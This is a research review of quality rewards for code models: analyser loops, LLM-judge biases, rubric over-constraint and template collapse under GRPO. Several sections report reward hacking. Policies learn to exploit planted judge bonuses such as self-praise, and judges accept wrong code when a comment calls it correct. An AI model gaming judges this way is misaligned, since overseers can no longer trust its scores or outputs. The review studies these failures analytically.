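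The review also describes side effects of training on a reward, including changes in length. Earlier research on training from human preferences found that a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement, and GRPO can lengthen outputs, especially incorrect ones. Analyser-only rewards tend to shorten code instead. Length also affects comment density and complexity measures, so a judge that rates readability may partly be responding to length. Kadam found no study of code that controls for this. Length may also have influenced Robeyns and Aitchison's annotators, because the quality-trained model wrote shorter code on average.

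Code that passes a static analyser can still be unacceptable to a reviewer. In one study that Kadam cites, human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed the analyser CodeQL.

Kadam tested this difference in a new experiment with four models. In the analyser loop, a model wrote a program, received up to three findings at a time from Pylint and two security tools, and revised its code. The loop kept a revision only if it passed the public tests and had fewer findings. It ran at inference time and did not change the models' weights. For comparison, Kadam drew four separate programs from each model, discarded those that failed the public tests, and kept the one with the fewest weighted findings.

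By the analysers' count, the loop's code had 7.5 to 10.5 fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines than the four-sample method's code, but it was no more readable. An LLM judge rated it lower on all four models, by 0.17 to 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Two human raters also scored it slightly lower, although the difference was within the margin of error. The judge did prefer the loop's code to a single ordinary attempt on three of the four models.

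In the same study, Kadam trained two Gemma 4 models with GRPO, rewarding solutions that passed the tests with no analyser findings. With four-sample selection applied both before and after training, the training removed about a third of the remaining maintainability issues. The judge's rating rose by only 0.03 points for one model and 0.17 for the other, and the human ratings barely changed. Many of the removed findings may therefore have concerned conventions that matter little to a reader, though some could still matter when another programmer has to change the code.

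This result looks less favourable than the 78.6% preference that Robeyns and Aitchison found, but the two comparisons differ. Their problems started from deliberately poor programs, and the model trained without the quality score often left obvious clutter in its answers. Kadam's comparison was with the cleanest of four programs, so there was less to improve. Kadam also did not train a model on tests alone, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the analyser score.

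### Did the solutions become more alike?

Robeyns and Aitchison, and Yao and colleagues, each trained the same code models with and without a quality score. Neither team measured whether the score narrowed the models' solutions, which would require sampling many programs per problem from each version and comparing their surface style, implementation and approach. Kadam scored correctness, maintainability, efficiency and security, but not variety.

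Average pass rates can't show whether a model varies its answers. Suppose one model always gives the same answer to a problem and is right on 70% of problems. Another varies its answers, and each attempt at any problem has an independent 70% chance of being right. Both pass 70% of single attempts. With three attempts per problem, the first model still solves 70% of problems, while the second finds at least one correct answer for about 97%.

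Ouyang and colleagues used a stricter rule, which counted a problem as solved only if all three sampled programs passed. Under that rule, the first model in the example would score 70% and the second 34%. A model can gain on this measure by becoming more consistent, without solving any new problems. Some of DiffuCoder's gain on HumanEval could reflect less variety among its samples, but we can't distinguish that from an improvement in skill using the benchmark score alone.

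## Which coding styles do LLM judges favour?

Researchers have to infer an LLM judge's coding preferences by experiment, because they can't look them up as they can a static analyser's rules. They change something that doesn't affect what a program computes, such as a comment, and run the judge again. If the verdict changes, the judge is responding to the edit and not to the program's behaviour.

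*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on six judges: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Llama 3.1 models. It used 200 programming-contest problems for each of C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Each problem had one correct and one incorrect human-written solution, with the comments removed. Without running the code, the judges had to decide whether each solution was correct.

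The researchers then made six kinds of change to the code. Four added a comment that called the code correct, attributed it to an expert, attributed it to a beginner or misdescribed the task. One of the others replaced the variable names with random 24-letter strings, and the last added a function that the program never calls. The table shows, in percentage points, how three of these changes affected the share of wrong Python programs that a judge accepted as correct.

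| Judge | Comment "correct code" | Claim of expertise | Random 24-letter names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +12.1 | +2.3 | +7.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +11.7 | +3.3 | +11.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +15.4 | −0.6 | +11.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +25.4 | 0.0 | +1.6 |

A two-word comment raised GPT-4o's acceptance of wrong programs from 37% to 49%. The judges also accepted more of the correct programs, so the comment made them more likely to answer "correct" whether or not the code worked. Claims of expertise had little effect, but presenting the author as a beginner cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance of correct Python programs by 11 points. A comment that misdescribed the task caused a larger drop, of 24 points for GPT-4o.

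Moon and colleagues replaced variable names that people had chosen with names of different lengths. One-letter names lowered Gemini's acceptance, but random names of two or more letters raised it, and longer ones raised it further. Because the long names were gibberish, this result does not show a preference for descriptive names. Large amounts of dead code had a similar effect. Adding one unused function produced no clear pattern across the judges, but adding eight unused functions made Python programs about six times as long and raised Gemini's acceptance of wrong programs from 37% to 53%.

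Asking Gemini to write test cases before its verdict reduced the average shift on wrong programs from 8.4 to 4.1 points. It also lowered Gemini's accuracy on unaltered code from 71.6% to 66.8%.

All these verdicts are about correctness, which a test-based reward already measures. If a developer gives credit for quality only to programs that pass the tests, a failing program can't gain credit through its comments. The judges' weaknesses could still affect which of several passing programs gets the highest quality score, although Moon and colleagues did not ask their judges to rate style.

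### Are newer judges harder to sway?

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, kept the code the same and changed what the prompt told the judge about it. Their judges compared pairs of answers, one good and one bad, in code generation, code repair and test writing. Each of the 5,352 pairs came with a short note about the two candidates. For the two open models, the researchers report results with the good answer listed first and with it listed second. The note always described the first candidate in the same way.

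One note described the first candidate as following a standard expert handbook and the second as taking a "non-canonical approach". In code generation, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first candidate 58% of the time without a note and 77% with this one. Qwen3-4B's rate rose only from 46% to 50%, and the model gave a usable verdict in fewer than half of all cases.

Tone mattered even more. When the note described the first answer as confident and the second as hesitant, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first answer 92% of the time, almost regardless of which was right. Describing the first answer as long and detailed instead cut its share to 29%. Moon and colleagues had found that extra code raised acceptance, so a judge may penalise length when a note points it out but reward it in the code itself. However, the two studies used different judges.

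Zhao and colleagues also tested a GPT model, but they report only the cases in which the note described the correct answer. The handbook note raised the model's accuracy in code generation from 80% to 84%, and the verbosity note lowered it to 70%. A stronger judge therefore responds to such notes too, but these results don't measure how often a flattering note would lead it to choose a wrong answer.

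*Bias in the Loop* can't show whether newer judges are more robust, because two of its judges are small and it did not repeat the changes to comments and names. The best evidence on more recent models concerns the order of the candidates. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) showed models two working Python programs and then swapped their order. GPT-5 mini chose the same program both times in 63% of cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 55% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Choosing at random would give 50%.

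A rubric judge that scores one answer at a time can't make this error. But the result is a reason not to assume that newer models judge code more consistently.

### What judges weigh in real code

Planted comments and random names can mislead a judge, but they are rare in ordinary code. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) started from choices developers had made in their own work. They gave 13 judges about 500 pairs of answers from each of three settings: completions inside an editor, edits requested by a developer, and chat.

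The researchers used a language model to label which answer in each pair did better on qualities such as clarity or error handling. They then fitted one statistical model to the developers' choices and a separate one to each judge's choices. Comparing the weights in these models shows which qualities influenced the judges' choices more than the developers'.

In completions and edits, judges gave less weight to explicit, clear code than developers did, so they did not simply favour textbook code more. One completion task asked for a function that counts, for each day, how many consecutive earlier days had a stock price no higher than that day's. The developer chose a version that wrote out the first day's result before the loop. Five of the eight judges with a stable verdict preferred a shorter version that left this case implicit.

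In chat, the judges leaned toward more template-like responses. They gave more weight than developers did to explanations of the code, and preferred longer explanations where developers preferred shorter ones. The judges also gave less weight to technical creativity and to detail specific to the developer's problem. Because these preferences concern the text around the code as well as the code itself, they give more reason to worry about uniform explanations than about uniform programs.

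The gaps between LLM judges and developers are large. GPT-5 matched the developer's choice on 54% of completions and Claude Sonnet 4 on 56%. A verdict counted as wrong if it changed when the options were shown in a different order. On a sample of 30 completions, the majority of human annotators matched the developer 83% of the time. With 500 pairs per setting, the weights for individual qualities are less certain than the overall gap.

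There is less evidence that judges' style preferences extend to the choice of algorithm. Mokhova and colleagues read 20 pairs in which GPT-5 mini and at least one expert disagreed about computational complexity. In some, the model brought in comments, readability or how typical of Python the code looked, and this sometimes led it to choose a slower implementation because it looked simpler. A reward based on such verdicts could favour the duplicate finder with nested loops over the one with a hash set. The sample is small and was selected for disagreement, so it can't show how common this is.

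Asking a judge which style it prefers doesn't help much either. Mokhova and colleagues first asked models to choose between two descriptions, such as "minimal" and "extensive" commenting, and then between two programs that fitted those descriptions. The two choices agreed in 25% of cases for GPT-5 mini, 27% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 35% for Gemini 3 Flash, so these models usually chose the program that contradicted their stated preference. Developers have to test a judge on code to find out what it will reward.

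### Tastes learned from people

Some judges learn their preferences from human decisions. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained reward models for code on more than 350,000 pairs of programs in which one is preferable on a stated criterion: correctness, speed, memory use, security, or readability and maintainability combined. Many of the pairs come from merged GitHub commits, which are changes that a project accepted. Paul and colleagues built the models because existing ones had limited ability to judge code on anything beyond correctness.

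A developer can ask a Themis model to score any subset of the five criteria, for example security without readability. This is an advantage over a single overall rating, which mixes the criteria. But a model trained on accepted changes will probably learn the conventions of the projects that accepted them, as well as what made the changes worthwhile.

Meta's system for reviewing code draws on a narrower group, the company's own engineers. Wong, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *A Note on Code Quality Score*, trained one Llama model to find faults and another to check its findings, starting from about 5,000 changes that those engineers had reviewed. In one example, the system points out that two files contain the same logic for fetching a setting. More than 5,000 engineers have used it, and they rate about 60% of its comments as helpful. The system does not supply a training reward, but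 a reward built the same way would train a model towards one company's standards.

Human ratings may also favour what is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, compared nearly 7,000 pairs of chat answers that people had rated equally correct. Raters tended to find the answer more helpful if a base model, one trained only to predict text, gave it a higher probability. The researchers describe this by writing the reward as

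$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base model and $\alpha$ is the strength of the preference. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. A value of zero would mean no preference for familiar text.

This changes what happens when two outputs are equally good. With this reward, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ becomes

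$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta} \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, the exponent is 3, so a solution that the starting model produces twice as often as an equally good alternative ends up eight times as common. With a test-based reward alone, the ratio would stay at two to one. The estimates come from general chat answers, so the strength of the effect in code ratings is unknown.

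A developer can also build a stylistic preference into the rubric. Moonshot AI had its model Kimi K2 use rubrics to compare its own answers to open-ended requests. The Kimi Team (2025) reports in *Kimi K2* that these rubrics forbid opening compliments and statements about why the answer is good. The team warns that because the rubrics discourage hedging and reward a single clear answer, they may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous. These requests were not coding tasks, but the warning is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that a confident tone strongly affected their small code judge.

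### How a policy finds a judge's bias

A judge's bias affects training only if the policy produces answers that trigger it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by planting biases in the reward, in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, CHERRL, gives each answer an ordinary rubric score and adds 0.5 if a second judge finds a chosen feature. The feature is a set of words, a fixed format, a blessing or self-praise. Because the researchers know both parts of the reward, they can see when the policy starts exploiting the bonus.

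Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction following and health questions, not on code. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. They suggest that in the other two, the model produced the feature too rarely to learn it in time.

The feature's link with good answers partly explains when the exploitation began. Wang and colleagues measured this link over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio. If 60% of good answers and 40% of poor ones have a feature, the odds are 60 to 40 among good answers and 40 to 60 among poor ones. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25. A ratio of 1 means there is no link, and a ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in poor answers.

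| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step when hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, the policy found a feature sooner if it was more closely tied to good answers. Training makes good answers more likely, so features that usually accompany them become more common too. Although there were only six runs with one small model, the order was the same in both tasks.

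How fast a bias then spread depended on how easily the model could produce the feature. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the words every time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the fixed format only 66% of the time. The format also spread much more slowly once the model had started using it in training, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% prevalence whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. The size of the bonus may have mattered so little partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can cancel a reward's weight.

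The damage also depended on the bonus. On HealthBench, a test of health answers, ordinary rubric training raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the self-praise bonus, the score fell to 36.1, but with the bonus for certain words it was still 44.4.

If the same pattern holds for code, a model would easily discover and quickly exploit a judge's bias toward docstrings or type hints, because it can add them to almost any program and they probably appear often in working code. A bias toward an unusual algorithm would take longer to discover, because the model would first have to sample that algorithm and get it right. Training would therefore amplify a judge's biases toward conventional code before equally strong biases toward unconventional code. Nobody has yet run CHERRL on code, and ordinary judges have many small biases at once, unlike judges with a planted bias.

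### The case for conventional code

A preference for conventional code is not necessarily a bias. Most code has readers other than its author, and they rely on familiar patterns to read it quickly. When they meet an unfamiliar loop, they stop to look for a reason, which wastes time if there is none. More time is wasted when more people share the code, which is why Wong and colleagues stress quality in codebases where many engineers work at once.

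Experiments on programmers support this argument. In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), Soloway and Ehrlich asked novice and advanced programmers to fill in a missing line in short programs. Advanced programmers did much better than novices when the program followed common conventions, but lost most of that advantage when the program broke them. In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend* (2019), Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt had 72 professional developers look for defects in code. The developers worked 19% faster when identifier names were whole words than when the names were letters or abbreviations.

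These results help separate taste from bias. Readers perform better with names made of real words, which supports rewarding them, but Moon and colleagues' judges rewarded strings of random letters that would slow a reader down. Familiarity is harder to classify. In chat ratings it looks like a bias, because it raises an answer's score without making the answer more correct. But familiarity also helps make code easy to read, so some of the same preference is justified there.

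Rewarding some conventions is easier to justify than rewarding others. Mokhova and colleagues had 73 experts compare pairs of working Python programs, with three experts rating their preference on each pair from 0 to 5. On readability, two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.49 points on average, the smallest gap of the four qualities tested. On commenting, they differed by 1.93 points, almost the same as the 1.94 expected from uniformly random ratings. A judge that always rewards more comments therefore enforces a convention that experts hardly agree on.

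Conventions also vary between projects. Mittal and colleagues suggest that judges may undervalue clarity in completions because clarity can depend on team conventions that the visible code does not reveal. A general-purpose judge without that context can only apply its default conventions, and a model trained on its scores would follow those defaults in every project.

The experiments on readers tested names and familiar patterns in short programs. They give a reason to prefer one way of writing a hash-set solution over another, but no reason to prefer a hash set to sorting. The choice between those two methods depends on speed, memory and the data, but a rubric that specifies one method can decide it before the judge reads any code.

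## Do rubrics mark down correct solutions that take another route?

Suppose a prompt asks for a Python program that reads a CSV file, which stores a table as text with commas between the values. A rubric could require the program to handle commas inside quoted values. A program can meet that criterion with Python's built-in `csv` module, the pandas library or its own parser. If the criterion is instead "uses the `csv` module", the pandas version loses points even though it reads the file just as well.

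*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a sound rubric for the same task, which checks quoted commas and leaves the choice of library open. The paper lists eight ways rubrics fail. One, "Misaligned or Rigid", includes over-constraint, where the rubric demands a particular tool, method, structure or format when reasonable alternatives would also satisfy the prompt. Strictness isn't a fault if the user asked for it, so when the prompt says to use the `csv` module, the rubric should check for it.

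Rubrics can easily over-constrain solutions when the rubric writer works from a reference solution, as Gunjal and colleagues' writer did in medicine and science. A reference shows one way to do the task, but not which parts the task requires and which its author happened to choose. A writer that sees `csv.reader` in a reference program has to infer that other libraries would also work. If it doesn't, the rubric rewards resemblance to the reference, as Wei and colleagues' similarity score did.

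### How often rubrics are too rigid

Qi and colleagues had three experts label the faults in rubrics from five public sources. The experts found the "Misaligned or Rigid" fault in 63.2% of the human-written rubrics and 20.0% of the model-generated ones. The label also covers rubrics that grade the wrong thing, so the share that are over-constrained is at most this high. The samples seem to be small, since the percentages match 12 of 19 rubrics and 6 of 30. The experts also agreed less often on this label than on any other. The human-written rubrics were for conversations and research reports, so the higher figure isn't evidence about code.

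The experts found subjective wording without an objective standard in 86.7% of the generated rubrics, compared with 52.6% of the human-written ones. A criterion such as "the code is well structured" doesn't exclude any method, but it leaves the decision to the judge's own preferences. A more precise criterion reduces the judge's influence, but its writer may name one particular method.

### Rubrics that name the code to change

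In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, the agent that writes the rubric has no reference patch. It runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, explores the project as it stood before the fix, and writes about 20 criteria. The criteria cover which code the patch edits, whether it does what the issue asks, whether it avoids cheating and collateral damage, and how the program should behave afterwards. GPT-5 then reads each proposed patch and judges which criteria it meets, without running any code.

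The resulting scores agree well with the tests. On patches by Qwen3-32B, the area under the ROC curve was 0.886, so a random passing patch outscored a random failing one about 89% of the time. The researchers also used the rubrics to pick the best of 16 patches by Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, and 54.2% of the chosen patches passed the tests. When a judge instead picked the patch most similar to a stand-in reference written by an agent, 49.6% passed. The researchers suggest that ranking by similarity can place a correct patch too low because it looks different from the reference.

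Some rubric criteria still prescribe a route. The prompt tells the writer to think of an approach and then tie every criterion to exact files and names in the code. One of the printed rubrics, for a bug in Django, limits the change to lines 1218–1230 of one file. Another concerns a crash when a user saves a Matplotlib figure object after aligning its labels. One criterion accepts a fix in either the `Grouper` or the `Figure` class, but another requires a change to the file that contains `Figure`. The patch printed with the rubric changes only `Grouper`.

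Such precision helps in choosing patches that pass. When the same model wrote rubrics without access to the repository, its criteria were vaguer and the chosen patches passed less often, by 4.0 percentage points for one model's patches and 1.4 for the other's. Some over-constraint can also be harmless when the rubric is used to pick one patch out of 16, because a correct patch can be marked down as long as another correct patch wins. Over-constraint matters more in training, because GRPO uses the score of every patch in the group.

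### When the tests pass but the rubric score is low

The paper also examines disagreements between tests and rubrics on a sample of 100 issues. When a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric, 54% of the rubric failures pointed to a plausible problem, such as a missed root cause or an unhandled edge case. The other 46% were of little use. They included over-specified fixes, purely stylistic complaints, duplicate criteria, scoring errors and several other faults, so over-specified fixes account for at most 46% of the failures, and probably much less.

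GPT-5 assigned these labels, using the reference patch and the tests as its standard. A labeller that treats the reference patch as the right answer may not flag a rubric for requiring that patch's method, so the labels could understate over-specification.

A rubric can contain both useful and over-specified criteria. In one Matplotlib bug, saving a figure with a small inset plot caused a crash because the code looked for a drawing object through a figure attribute that was never set. The candidate patch returned a box of zero size instead. It passed the tests, but Matplotlib then ignored the inset when it fitted the figure's margins. The rubric rightly requires the inset to keep its position and size, but three of its 22 criteria also require the patch to set `self.figure`. A patch that got the drawing object directly from the inset's own figure would also stop the crash but could fail all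 three.

### Rewarding the expected edit

Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, put criteria of this kind into a training reward. Their rubrics name the files, classes or functions that the agent should find relevant and the kind of edit it should make. They also reward orderly work within a reasonable number of steps. A learned reward model uses the rubric to give each completed run a score $s$ between 0 and 1. The reward is then

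$$R = \begin{cases} (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if the tests fail} \\ \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if the tests pass} \end{cases}$$

where $\gamma$ lies between 0.5 and 1. A passing run earns at least $\gamma$ and a failing run at most $1-\gamma$. A correct fix in an unexpected file therefore always outranks a failed attempt in the expected one.

The formula does not give the same protection against other passing runs. Suppose all four runs in a group pass. Three edit the expected function and get a rubric score of 0.9, while the fourth fixes the bug elsewhere and gets 0.5. The weight on quality cancels when every run passes, so whatever the value of $\gamma$, the advantages are +0.58 for each of the three and −1.73 for the fourth, and training makes the fourth solution less likely even though it is correct.

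The result is different if some runs fail. Suppose $\gamma = 0.75$, two runs pass with rubric scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and two fail with scores of 0.4 and 0.2. The passing run with the lower score gets an advantage of +0.88, not far below the other's +1.11. The pressure against alternative fixes should therefore grow as the model improves and every run passes in more of the groups.

On SWE-bench Verified, the rubric reward raised the share of issues solved by the 30-billion-parameter model from 61.1% with tests alone to 63.5%, and the model used about 10% fewer tokens. Han and colleagues don't report whether correct fixes in unexpected places lost points. Since the rubrics also cover working habits, we can't tell whether the gain came partly from the rubrics naming the expected files.

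The expected solution also influences the agent outside this reward. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers built demonstrations by choosing each step by a score based partly on whether an edit matched the hidden repair. After training, they used the rubric to choose the agent's next action from several candidates. This could steer the agent away from an unusual but correct route before its finished patch was tested. Even so, this kind of guidance raised the 30-billion-parameter model's result further, to 71.2%.

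### A writer that knows only the length of the solution

Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, adapted Agentic Rubrics and tried to remove its preference for one solution. Their writer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. All it learns from the reference patch is the number of changed lines, $L$, which sets the approximate number of criteria:

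$$N = \min\left(60,\ \text{round}\left(8 + \frac{L}{12}\right)\right)$$

The median reference patch changes seven lines, so its rubric should have about nine criteria. The rubric writer's instructions call for criteria that any correct implementation can meet, and warn against requiring a particular function name, expression or location unless the issue does. An automatic search refined these instructions, favouring versions that led to full marks for passing patches but not for failing ones.

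Gerek and colleagues then scored 7,291 patches by fifteen systems on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. To test whether resemblance to the reference affected the score, they masked variable names in the added code, so that a renamed copy still counted as similar, and then split the code into sequences of three tokens. They classed a passing patch as different if it contained less than half of the reference's sequences, and 38% of passing patches met that definition.

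| Passing patches | Mean score | Mean score for where and what to edit | Chance of outscoring a failing patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the reference | 0.872 | 0.793 | 88.5% |
| Different from the reference | 0.777 | 0.680 | 75.9% |

The last column covers only the 198 issues that had passing patches of both kinds. On these issues, a failing patch beat a correct one about 24% of the time when the correct patch differed from the reference, and 12% of the time when it was similar. Because both figures come from the same issues, differences in difficulty between issues can't explain the gap.

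Gerek and colleagues attribute the gap to criteria that describe where and how the reference patch changes the code. The gap may also arise partly because patches that differ from the reference have more faults that the tests miss, and partly because the writer remembers some of the reference patches, which were public before its training. Separating these causes would require people to review the criteria, and the study doesn't measure how many criteria are over-specified.

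Most passing patches still scored well. Only 7.8% scored at or below 0.51, the average for failing patches. The typical penalty for a different solution is therefore modest, but GRPO can magnify it when every attempt passes.

### Does it help to tell the writer to accept other methods?

The instruction doesn't always work. For example, one Django task is to stop including a model's default sort order when grouping database results. Two of the rubric's criteria require the patch to put a guard in a named function and to recognise the default order through an existing internal flag, `_meta_ordering`. Gerek and colleagues acknowledge that these criteria describe how the reference solution works, not what the task requires. Together they account for 6 of the rubric's 24 points.

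One patch passed the tests using a different mechanism from the one in the rubric, but scored only 2 points out of 24, or 0.08. It deserved to lose some points because it also changed how grouping works when a programmer explicitly asks for a sort order. But the researchers say three of the judge's other verdicts could reasonably have gone the other way. If those three verdicts were reversed and the two criteria about the mechanism were removed, the patch would score 9 out of 18, or 0.50.

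Hiding the reference can't fully prevent this problem, since a writer that studies the code may arrive at the same solution on its own. The prompt may make this more likely. Gerek and colleagues kept much of the original Agentic Rubrics prompt, so their writer still had to think of an approach first and tie each criterion to exact names in the code. It also had to reconcile this with new instructions not to require specific names that other correct solutions might lack.

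A rubric can also favour a solution that differs from the reference. In another Django issue, a date field crashed when a user entered an enormous year. The merged fix returned the hard-coded text "0-0-0", but thirteen of the fifteen systems used the field's existing fallback text. The rubric required that fallback, so nine of their patches scored 1.0, while the merged fix scored 0.77. A reward based on this rubric would push a model towards the solution that most models already choose.

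None of the fifteen patches passed the tests for that issue, because the tests require "0-0-0", which does not appear in the issue. Tests can therefore reject solutions that take another route too. Gerek and colleagues cite an OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently. The audit found serious problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of those tasks. In one case, the tests import a helper function that is not named in the issue, so a working solution without that function fails.

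We don't know how much the instruction helps, because the researchers did not score the same patches with rubrics written without it. The human-written patches that the projects merged allow a rough comparison. They averaged 0.82 under the Claude Sonnet 4.5 rubrics in *Agentic Rubrics*, which were written without the instruction, and 0.81 under the newer rubrics. The two studies used different rubric writers and judges, which could hide a real benefit. Even with the instruction, the rubrics did not give every accepted solution full marks.

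Solutions sometimes lose points because the judge grades equivalent code inconsistently, not because a criterion is over-specified. In one case, four systems submitted patches that made only the same one-line change to a Django setting. Under the same rubric, three scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24.

Scores also vary with the choice of criteria. When the writer produced a new rubric for the same issue, a patch's score changed by 0.11 on average, slightly more than the score gap between similar and different solutions. Averaging over several rubrics would reduce this variation, but not a preference that all the rubrics share. If a developer writes one rubric per prompt and reuses it throughout training, the model will have to meet the same arbitrary criteria each time.

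Checking finished rubrics could supplement the instruction. When Qi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 their definitions, it detected the "Misaligned or Rigid" fault with an F1 score of 0.75, where 1 would mean no missed faults and no false alarms. That is good enough to flag rubrics for human review, but not to guarantee that the unflagged ones are fair.

### Milestones in mathematical proofs

Graders of mathematical proofs face the same problem, and they have no tests to confirm that an unfamiliar solution works. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur et al., 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write proofs for olympiad problems in natural language. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a seven-point grading scheme for each problem, and a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, applied the schemes during GRPO training. Each scheme awards points for intermediate steps and lists mistakes that earn no points or cap the total score.

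One example rubric gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it is periodic. A correct proof could establish periodicity without mentioning the inequality or any bound. A judge that searches the text for each checkpoint would give this proof 2 points out of 7. But a periodic sequence takes only finitely many values, so it is bounded, and a judge that credits what the proof implies would give at least 6 points. The last point depends on whether the judge sees the inequality as necessary or as a step on one route.

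Checkpoints that state results allow more methods than checkpoints that state steps, just as "handles quoted commas" allows more solutions than "uses the `csv` module". They are also harder to grade, because the judge must work out what an unfamiliar argument establishes. Qu and colleagues found that the Qwen3 models they tried as judges were already unable to apply every part of the schemes reliably.

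Even one lost point can have a large effect in training. Qu and colleagues sampled 16 proofs per problem and used no KL penalty. If 15 proofs earn 7 points and a complete proof by another method earns 6, the standard GRPO formula gives the 6-point proof an advantage of about −3.87. Such groups were probably rare early in training, because the researchers had removed problems that the starting model solved easily, but they would become more common as the model improved.

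The trained model scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, a test of olympiad proofs, and averaged higher across three benchmarks than some much larger open models. It therefore learned to write better proofs from the grading schemes. We can't tell from the scores whether it still finds several different proofs of the same theorem.

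## Do answers turn into templates during rubric training?

A model trained against a fixed rubric can end up using the same template for every question. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found this in medicine and science in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with GRPO, and describe the answers from late in training as mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists that satisfy criteria about structure but add little content. On science questions, every answer from late in training reached the length limit.

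Each training prompt came with a rubric of about 30 criteria in medicine and 27 in science, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. Every 20 steps, the researchers also tested the model on questions from outside the training set, taken from HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions, for science. Both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that had no part in the reward, graded these answers. Claude costs 20 times as much per token, so developers rarely train against a judge of that kind.

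On science, the 8-billion-parameter model's score from the outside judge peaked at 67.5% near step 200, then fell 21.5 points by step 600 while the training judge's score kept rising. In medicine, the outside judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell by less. The training judge's score there climbed to 72%, and the gap between the judges grew from 29 to 44 points.

A stricter judge would give lower scores throughout training, so strictness alone can't explain why one curve fell as the other rose. Claude could still have a bias that matters more as training goes on, such as scoring long answers too low. But the headers and placeholder lists suggest that the answers actually got worse.

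### Why shared criteria produce shared answers

Many criteria in these rubrics, such as "well-organized" or "uses clear language", recur across prompts, whereas a criterion about one drug affects the reward on only one prompt. A habit that satisfies "well-organized", such as opening with a bulleted summary, earns reward on every prompt with that criterion, whatever the summary contains. GRPO therefore reinforces the habit across the whole training set, much as it reinforced the biases that Wang and colleagues planted in a judge.

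Some criteria written for a single prompt also dictate the form of the answer. One science prompt asks for the probability that a die shows neither an odd number nor a multiple of 5. The answer is 1/2 and can be explained in a sentence, but the rubric has 16 criteria, including one for at least four numbered sections with descriptive headings. A medical prompt asks at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Its rubric calls for a brief answer, but also for a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors and the exact phrase "ligament laxity".

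A model that tries to meet all of these has little choice of format left. Qi and colleagues describe the same over-constraint on method.

### What policy entropy measures

Yang and colleagues track variety with policy entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. If the model gives token $v$ the probability $p(v)$, the entropy at that point is

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

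With natural logarithms, the value is 0 when one token is certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. Researchers usually average it over all the tokens the model writes.

Between steps 300 and 600, the 8-billion-parameter science model's entropy averaged 0.295. The average was 0.347 when the researchers dropped rubric criteria at random during training, and 0.356 when they dropped similar criteria together. If these are per-token averages in natural logarithms, they are equivalent to choosing among 1.34, 1.41 and 1.43 equally likely tokens. The medical runs ranked in the same order, with smaller gaps.

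Average token entropy is a poor measure of how varied a model's ideas are. Suppose a model chooses between two different solutions at even odds with a single token, and is certain of every token after that. Over a 500-token answer, its average entropy is 0.69/500, or 0.0014. Another model always gives the same solution but chooses between two equally likely synonyms at every tenth token. Its average entropy is 0.069, fifty times higher, although only its wording varies.

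Repetition lowers entropy too. After the same header has appeared five times in an answer, the sixth is easy to predict, so a padded answer can have low entropy even if it differs from the model's other answers to that prompt. The evidence of templates is also mainly about similarity between answers to different prompts. Yang and colleagues did not compare answers to the same prompt with each other, a comparison that would have tested narrowing directly.

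Low entropy by itself doesn't show that the rubric is the cause either, since d'Aliberti and colleagues found that models can lose variety when trained only on test-based rewards. The comparison with dropout is better evidence because those runs used the same prompts, rubrics and judge.

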